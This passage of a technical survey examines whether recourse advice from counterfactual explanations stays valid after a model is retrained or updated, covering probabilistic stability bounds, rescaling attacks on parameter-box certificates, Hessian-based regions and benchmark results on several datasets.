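Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, object that models can change drastically in parameter space while their predictions on realistic inputs hardly change. They replace the limit on distance with assumptions about outputs. They treat the new model as a random draw from those that retraining might produce, and assume that its expected output at every input equals the old model's output. They also assume that the variance of its output is small for realistic inputs, and that no model's output changes by more than γ per unit of input distance. Rescaling the weights does not affect these conditions.

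To assess a suggested point x, they draw k random points xᵢ around it and compute its stability,

R = the average of m(xᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖.

Their theorem states that M(x) is at least R − ε with a probability of at least

1 − exp(−kε²/(8(γₘ + γ)²σ²)),

where γₘ is the old model's own limit on how fast its output changes and σ is the spread of the random points in each direction. If R − ε is at least 0.5, the approval threshold, the new model will probably approve. The margin ε must be more than twice the largest average difference between the old and new models' outputs around x. The theorem therefore assumes in advance that the outputs near the suggested point won't change much.

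Hamman and colleagues used k = 1,000 and σ = 0.1 in their experiments. If γ = γₘ = 1 and ε = 0.05, those settings give a probability of at least 99.96 percent. But with 20 input features, the random points are about 0.44 from x on average, so the old model's average output around x would have to be at least 0.99 for R − ε to reach 0.5. If γ were 2, R − ε couldn't reach 0.5 for any x, because outputs can't exceed 1. Since γ is often unknown, Hamman and colleagues replace γ‖x − xᵢ‖ with |m(x) − m(xᵢ)| in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover this version.

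The practical version worked well in the paper's tests. Suggestions generated for a model of home-equity credit applications were checked against 50 new models trained from different initial weights. Only 38.8 percent of the suggestions requiring the least change remained valid, compared with 98.2 percent after adjustment for stability. The adjusted suggestions required about two and a half times as much change from applicants.

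The assumption that new outputs match the old ones on average is plausible when a model is retrained with a new random seed. It fails if the lender tightens its standards, because scores then fall on average. A model that keeps learning often changes for such reasons. Hamman and colleagues also prove that no advice is safe against a deliberate change, since someone can always construct a model that agrees with the old one almost everywhere but reverses the decision at the suggested point.

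### A rescaled copy with no useful radius

Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, prove that rescaling can leave the box approach with no useful radius. Their theorem concerns a ReLU network with one hidden layer and the output

W₂·max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂,

where the inputs lie between −1 and 1, b₂ is negative, and an output below zero means refusal. They require two things of the radius δ.

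The radius δ must be smaller than ‖W₂‖, the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of W₂. Otherwise the box includes a network with W₂ = 0, which refuses everyone because its output is always b₂, and no advice can be valid for every model in the box. The radius must also be large enough that changes of size δ in either layer alter the output by more than some amount q on at least one input. Otherwise changing that layer within the box barely affects the output, and being valid for every model in the box is a weak test of the advice.

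Multiplying W₁ and b₁ by α and dividing W₂ by α leaves the function the same but reduces the norm of the output weights to s = ‖W₂‖/α, so δ must be smaller than s. Changes of size δ in the first layer alter the hidden values by at most 2δ, and the output weights have a norm of at most s + δ after their own change. The first layer can therefore alter the output by at most 2δ(s + δ), which is less than 4s². Once α reaches 2‖W₂‖/√q, the bound 4s² is at most q, so no radius meets both requirements. If ‖W₂‖ is 2 and q is 0.1, multiplying the first layer by 13 is enough.

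For example, subtracting 0.5 from the toy network's output makes it refuse small inputs. At (u, v) = (100, 0.01), δ must be below 0.01, which keeps v below 0.02. Changing u by less than 0.01 therefore changes f(1) by less than 0.0002.

The theorem applies only to certificates with a single radius for the whole network. It shows that, for some copies of a network, such a certificate is either impossible to obtain or nearly empty, but it doesn't make any certificate false. Turbal and colleagues suggest that separate radii for each layer or weight might avoid the problem, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues already use regions with a separate range for every weight.

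Turbal and colleagues' own method freezes everything before the final layer. If ŵ is the current list of final weights and H is the Hessian of the training loss with respect to them, the method considers every w with

½(w − ŵ)ᵀH(w − ŵ) ≤ ε.

These are approximately the final layers whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For an applicant with feature vector φ, the lowest score that any of them gives is

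ŵ·φ − √(2ε·φᵀH⁻¹φ).

With a single feature equal to 1 and ε = 0.01, the subtracted term is 0.02 if H is 50 and 0.2 if H is 0.5. Advice therefore needs a larger margin above the threshold when the training data constrain the weights less. Rescaling a frozen feature and adjusting its weight to match doesn't affect the result, except through a small constant that the method adds to H.

Retraining the whole network changes φ, so the certificate no longer applies. Even so, 98 to 100 percent of the advice remained valid after retraining from new random seeds on the three datasets in the paper's main results. The box method did about as well on two of those datasets, at 98 and 100 percent, so this success isn't specific to the paper's choice of region.

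### Testing the guarantees against other kinds of change

Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared six robust methods and two simple ones on the same set of updates. They trained five small networks on each of four datasets (breast cancer, diabetes, wine quality and home-equity credit) and made 25 changed versions of every network for each kind of change in the table. The table shows the average percentage of test predictions that changed.

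| Kind of change | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| Retraining on a random resample of the data (bootstrap) | 4.92% |
| New architecture | 4.69% |
| New initial weights | 4.57% |
| Some training labels flipped | 3.69% |
| New training settings | 3.10% |
| Data added | 2.18% |
| Data removed | 1.87% |
| Bounded parameter perturbation | 0.95% |

The bounded perturbations, the changes a parameter-distance guarantee is designed to cover, affected predictions the least. The worst case could be higher than 0.95 percent, because Kostrzewa and Zięba chose the perturbations at random, with the maximum change per weight set between 0.001 and 0.05. When this limit is small enough, the worst change to n weights can alter an output by up to √n times as much as random changes of the same size typically do. The breast cancer networks have about 2,000 weights, so the factor could be as high as 45.

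One of the methods, APΔS, tests advice on 1,378 random parameter changes within a set radius. If the advice holds under all of them, one can be 99.9 percent confident that it would hold under at least 99.5 percent of such changes. On the breast cancer data, 94 percent of this method's advice held under the benchmark's bounded perturbations, but only 16 percent held under a new architecture and 11 percent under new initial weights.

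This collapse was not typical of all four datasets. Averaged over every kind of change, 58.5 percent of the method's advice remained valid on the breast cancer data, 83.5 percent on the diabetes data, and about 95 percent on the other two. The radius may explain part of the difference, because a larger radius forces the advice further from the decision boundary. Kostrzewa and Zięba set the radius from trial updates, which gave about 0.0075 for breast cancer, 0.01 for diabetes, and between 0.034 and 0.05 for the others. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only four datasets.

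RNCE, which Jiang and colleagues built on their box certificate, did much better. It guarded against changes of only 0.005 per weight, smaller than the APΔS radius on every dataset, yet its advice remained valid for 97.9 to 99.2 percent of the retrained and re-architected models. Kostrzewa and Zięba attribute this to their retraining procedures rather than to the certificate. They point out that a different procedure could invalidate much of the same advice without contradicting the guarantee.

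Much advice can survive without any certificate. One of the simple methods suggests a nearby example from the data without checking robustness. On the breast cancer data, 94.8 percent of its advice survived, compared with 98.5 percent for RNCE, and following the advice required almost the same amount of change with either method. The certificate may have helped more on the other datasets, where between 82 and 86 percent of the simple method's advice survived.

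A lender could widen the radius until it covers full retraining. Kostrzewa and Zięba tried this for APΔS, using the largest weight differences among independently initialized networks. The new radii were 0.62 to 0.71 for breast cancer and 0.89 to 0.96 for diabetes, roughly 90 times the earlier ones, even though new initial weights changed fewer than 5 percent of predictions on average. With these radii, the method found no advice for any of the 30 cases they tested. A limit wide enough to include these mostly harmless changes also includes models that invalidate any advice the method can find.

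### What stronger claims would need

A developer who wants to guarantee more than a distance has several options.

| Basis of the claim | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A verified constant or region for the actual reference model | A stated property for every weight setting in the region | Changes outside the region, including harmless conversions; deep networks get very small regions |
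| An invariant bound, such as the path metric | A limit on output change for all inputs up to a given size | Weights that change sign need extra steps; the bound can be enormous; it doesn't cover attention |
| Training only a final linear layer | A limit on output change for every input with bounded features | Any change to earlier layers; the model can learn less |
| Output tests with a stated input distribution | A limit on how often one version's outputs differ, with a stated confidence | Future versions, other distributions, and rare but severe changes |

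When a region is verified on a finite sample, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues add a margin for sampling error. Suppose a developer has 10,000 random examples and wants 95 percent confidence that the error rate stays below 10 percent. The worst error rate in the region on those examples must then be at most 8.8 percent. The developer needs fresh examples for this check, because examples used to construct the region would make it look safer than it is.

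The method's scaling problem also affects which layers can learn. The computed ranges widen most when early layers change, so the method may allow those layers almost no change. In a test with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained the whole network on the first task but only its final linear layer on later ones, so the result is evidence that the method can certify a linear layer, not a whole deep network.

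The certified property can also be weaker than it sounds. SafeAdapt guarantees that the agent's most probable action is safe. It checks this by requiring the n safe actions in a situation to have a combined probability above n/(n + 1). At least one of them then has a probability above 1/(n + 1), while every unsafe action has less than that. With three safe actions and one unsafe one, the agent can pass this check while giving the unsafe action a probability of 24 percent. This is harmless if the agent always takes its most probable action, as Anisimov and colleagues assume. It would be a serious problem in a language model that picks its words at random according to their probabilities.

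Training only the final linear layer gives a much stronger guarantee for a single token. In a language model with 4,096 features and RMSNorm before the final matrix, changing each row of that matrix by at most 0.0015 changes every token's score by less than 0.1. Each token's probability then changes by a factor of at most e^0.2, or about 1.22, on every prompt. A token with a probability of one in a million can't rise above 1.22 in a million, which would be very hard to establish by sampling. But the factor compounds over a response, reaching 7.4 for a particular sequence of 10 tokens and nearly 500 million for one of 100 tokens, so the guarantee is very weak for long responses.

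Output tests apply only to the version under test, so the developer has to repeat them after every update. The developer can instead test the update procedure. BetaRCE, one of the methods in Kostrzewa and Zięba's comparison, checks advice against 32 versions of a model, each trained on a different resample of the data. If all 32 approve, and every approval rate was equally plausible beforehand, the developer can be 95 percent confident that at least 91 percent of such versions would approve. If one refuses, the 91 percent falls to 86 percent. This claim doesn't involve weight distance, but it covers only versions that the same procedure produces. In the benchmark, more than 91 percent of BetaRCE's advice remained valid for every dataset and kind of change, including kinds that the 32 versions didn't represent.

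A developer could combine these options by training only the final layer, capping its distance from the reference model, and running whole tasks after each update to look for problems that build up over many steps. The cap would limit changes at single steps on untested prompts, and the task runs would check long responses on a known set of tasks.

Regulators of systems that keep changing may also ask for evidence about behavior before an update. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite US Food and Drug Administration guidelines that, as they describe them, allow pre-planned model updates only if the developer can show beforehand that the updates are safe. A limit on parameter distance could be the rule that every planned update must follow. To show safety, the developer would also have to show that every model within the limit has the required property, on stated inputs and with a stated confidence.
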